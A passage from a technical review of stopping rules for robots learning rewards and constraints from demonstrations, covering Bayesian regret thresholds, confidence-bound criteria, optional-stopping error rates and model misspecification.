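Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the "good enough" rule to unknown rewards. Their measure of regret is

$$\mathrm{nEVD}(\pi,R)=\frac{V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R-V^{\mathrm{rand}}_R},$$

where V*_R, V^π_R and V^rand_R are the expected returns under reward R of the best policy, the robot's policy and a policy that acts at random. A value of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and a value of 1 means it is no better than random. This lets the user set the threshold as a percentage.

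After every demonstration, the robot draws rewards from the posterior by MCMC, computes its regret under each one and sorts the results from lowest to highest. For 95% confidence and 1,000 samples, the 950th value would be the natural estimate of the upper bound on regret, but the method uses approximately the 961st to allow for sampling error. The robot stops if that value is below the threshold. The correction assumes independent samples, so a slowly mixing chain could still make the robot stop too early.

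Trinh and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules in four simulated environments. One stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy matches all of them.

- In the two environments with discrete states, the regret rule almost always judged correctly whether the policy was good enough. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule with held-out demonstrations.
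- The rule based on an unchanged policy needed slightly fewer demonstrations there but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same simply because successive demonstrations contain similar information.
- In the two continuous environments, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

The regret rule also tolerated some expert mistakes. It wrongly classified the data as sufficient less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. When all the demonstrations were ambiguous or redundant, the robot asked for more demonstrations.

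In a study with 11 people, the regret rule stopped collecting data after they had demonstrated 22% to 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. Participants also gave its policies higher average ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The posterior makes such small numbers possible. An older guarantee that doesn't use one would require about 1.6 million demonstrations for a regret of 0.1. For constraints, however, a designer should check the probability of a violation separately, because the percentage regret could be small even when a rare but serious violation is possible.

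### Stopping with confidence intervals and error bounds

ACOL, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, uses the "no change of policy" rule. It stops when it has no options left worth investigating, and returns the best option known to be permitted.

Yue and colleagues stop exploring an unknown environment when either of two conditions holds:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\mathcal C_k(s,a)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad\big\|\mu_0^{\top}(I-\gamma P\pi)^{-1}\mathcal C_k\big\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

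Here 𝒞_k is the bound on the error in the estimated cost, μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and P contains the transition probabilities. The left-hand condition requires a small error for every action in every state. With γ = 0.9 and a target accuracy of 0.1, each bound must be below 0.01, so one rarely visited state can delay stopping. The right-hand condition sums the errors along the paths a policy is likely to take, with less weight on later steps. The BEAR algorithm uses the left-hand condition, and PCSE applies the right-hand one to policies that might be optimal.

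For unknown rewards, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stops collecting data once its error bound at the starting state is at most a quarter of the target accuracy, and proves that this happens after a finite number of samples.

### Stopping at a favourable moment

All these rules base the decision to continue on the results so far. Statisticians call this optional stopping. *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping* notes that researchers widely consider it questionable to stop as soon as a p-value falls below 0.05, because doing so increases the rate of false positives.

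Optional stopping does not invalidate a correct posterior. The decision to stop depends only on data the robot has already seen, so its probability given those data is the same under every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' rule. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* makes the same point about the Bayes factor, which measures how much the data change the odds between two hypotheses. The argument would fail if a supervisor who knows the true constraint ended the session when the robot had identified it correctly, because that decision would itself be evidence about the constraint.

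The error rate for a particular hypothesis is another matter. Suppose the robot knows that B is allowed and gives a ban on A a prior probability of 0.2. It watches up to ten trips and declares A allowed as soon as the probability of a ban is at most 5%. We can compare this with checking only once, after the tenth trip:

| | Check after every trip | Check once, after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| If A is forbidden, chance of declaring it allowed | 12.8% | 0.2% |
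| Share of "allowed" verdicts that are wrong, if 20% of such routes are forbidden | 3.2% | less than 0.1% |
| Share that are wrong, if 50% are forbidden | 11.5% | 0.2% |

With the correct prior, only 3.2% of the early verdicts are wrong, which matches the robot's stated probabilities. But the robot would clear 12.8% of the forbidden routes, mostly because the expert's first trip was a mistake. A wrong prior also does much more harm when the robot stops early, because there is less data to correct it.

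This agrees with the simulations of de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*. They stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The stated odds were right on average when the true values were drawn from the prior, but the odds at early stops were clearly too high when the true value was fixed at a plausible one. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that the guarantee of odds being right on average fails if the prior depends on when the experiment stops, as some default priors do.

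De Heide and Grünwald also explain that if the hypothesis under test is a single, fully specified model with even prior odds, rejecting it when its posterior odds fall below α gives a frequentist error rate of at most α, however often the researcher checks the data. This guarantee typically fails for a hypothesis that covers many models. "A is forbidden" is usually such a hypothesis, because it doesn't specify the size of the penalty or which other routes are forbidden.

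ACOL also has this protection, but with different drawbacks. Its standard version fixes each batch of measurements in advance, can stop only at the end of a batch, and discards earlier measurements when it starts a new one. A second version checks after every measurement, using intervals that are valid at all times simultaneously, but its guarantee is weaker by a factor of √d for d features. In the driving simulation, replacing the theoretical intervals with narrower, hand-tuned ones reduced the number of queries from about 100,000 to about 1,000. The tuned algorithm still found the right answer when the intervals were not too narrow, but without a guarantee.

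Confidence-aware ICRL has no such correction. A constraint that is too lax makes a high reward easier to reach, so the test is most likely to stop data collection when the constraint is wrong in this dangerous way. If each of three checks had an independent 20% chance of producing a constraint that is too lax, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. The true figure is probably lower because each check reuses the earlier demonstrations. A person should still review the final policy's trips before the robot uses it.

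### When more of the same data cannot help

A posterior can also stop changing because more data would add no information. For example, if the prior odds of a ban on the storeroom are even and the demonstrated trips provide no evidence about it, the entropy of the posterior on the ban stays at 1 bit after any number of trips. A rule that waits for entropy to fall would keep requesting demonstrations forever, while a rule that stops when the estimate no longer changes would stop at once, with the ban still unresolved.

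The robot can recognise this situation by comparing the remaining entropy with the expected information gain from another demonstration. If the entropy is high but the gain is close to zero, the robot needs a different kind of query, such as a direct question. If no planned route passes the storeroom, it can leave the question open until one does. Similarly, the forbidden cells that Yue and colleagues' algorithms never found could matter to an agent with another destination.

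More data can also make a robot certain of something false. Suppose A is forbidden only at night, half of the expert's trips are at night, and the robot's hypotheses ignore the time of day. After 100 trips, 39 of them on A, 50 on B and 11 on C, the robot puts the probability that A is forbidden below 1 in 100,000. Under all four rules it would stop collecting data, and it would then use A at night.

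The mistake is detectable from the trips, because the expert would have used A about 69 times, not 39, if it were always allowed. Before stopping, the robot should therefore check whether its most probable hypothesis predicts the data it already has. Sorting the trips by time of day would suggest the missing hypothesis, "A is forbidden at night". If the trips at each time of day divide roughly as expected, they favour this hypothesis over "nothing is forbidden" by more than 10¹⁶ to 1.
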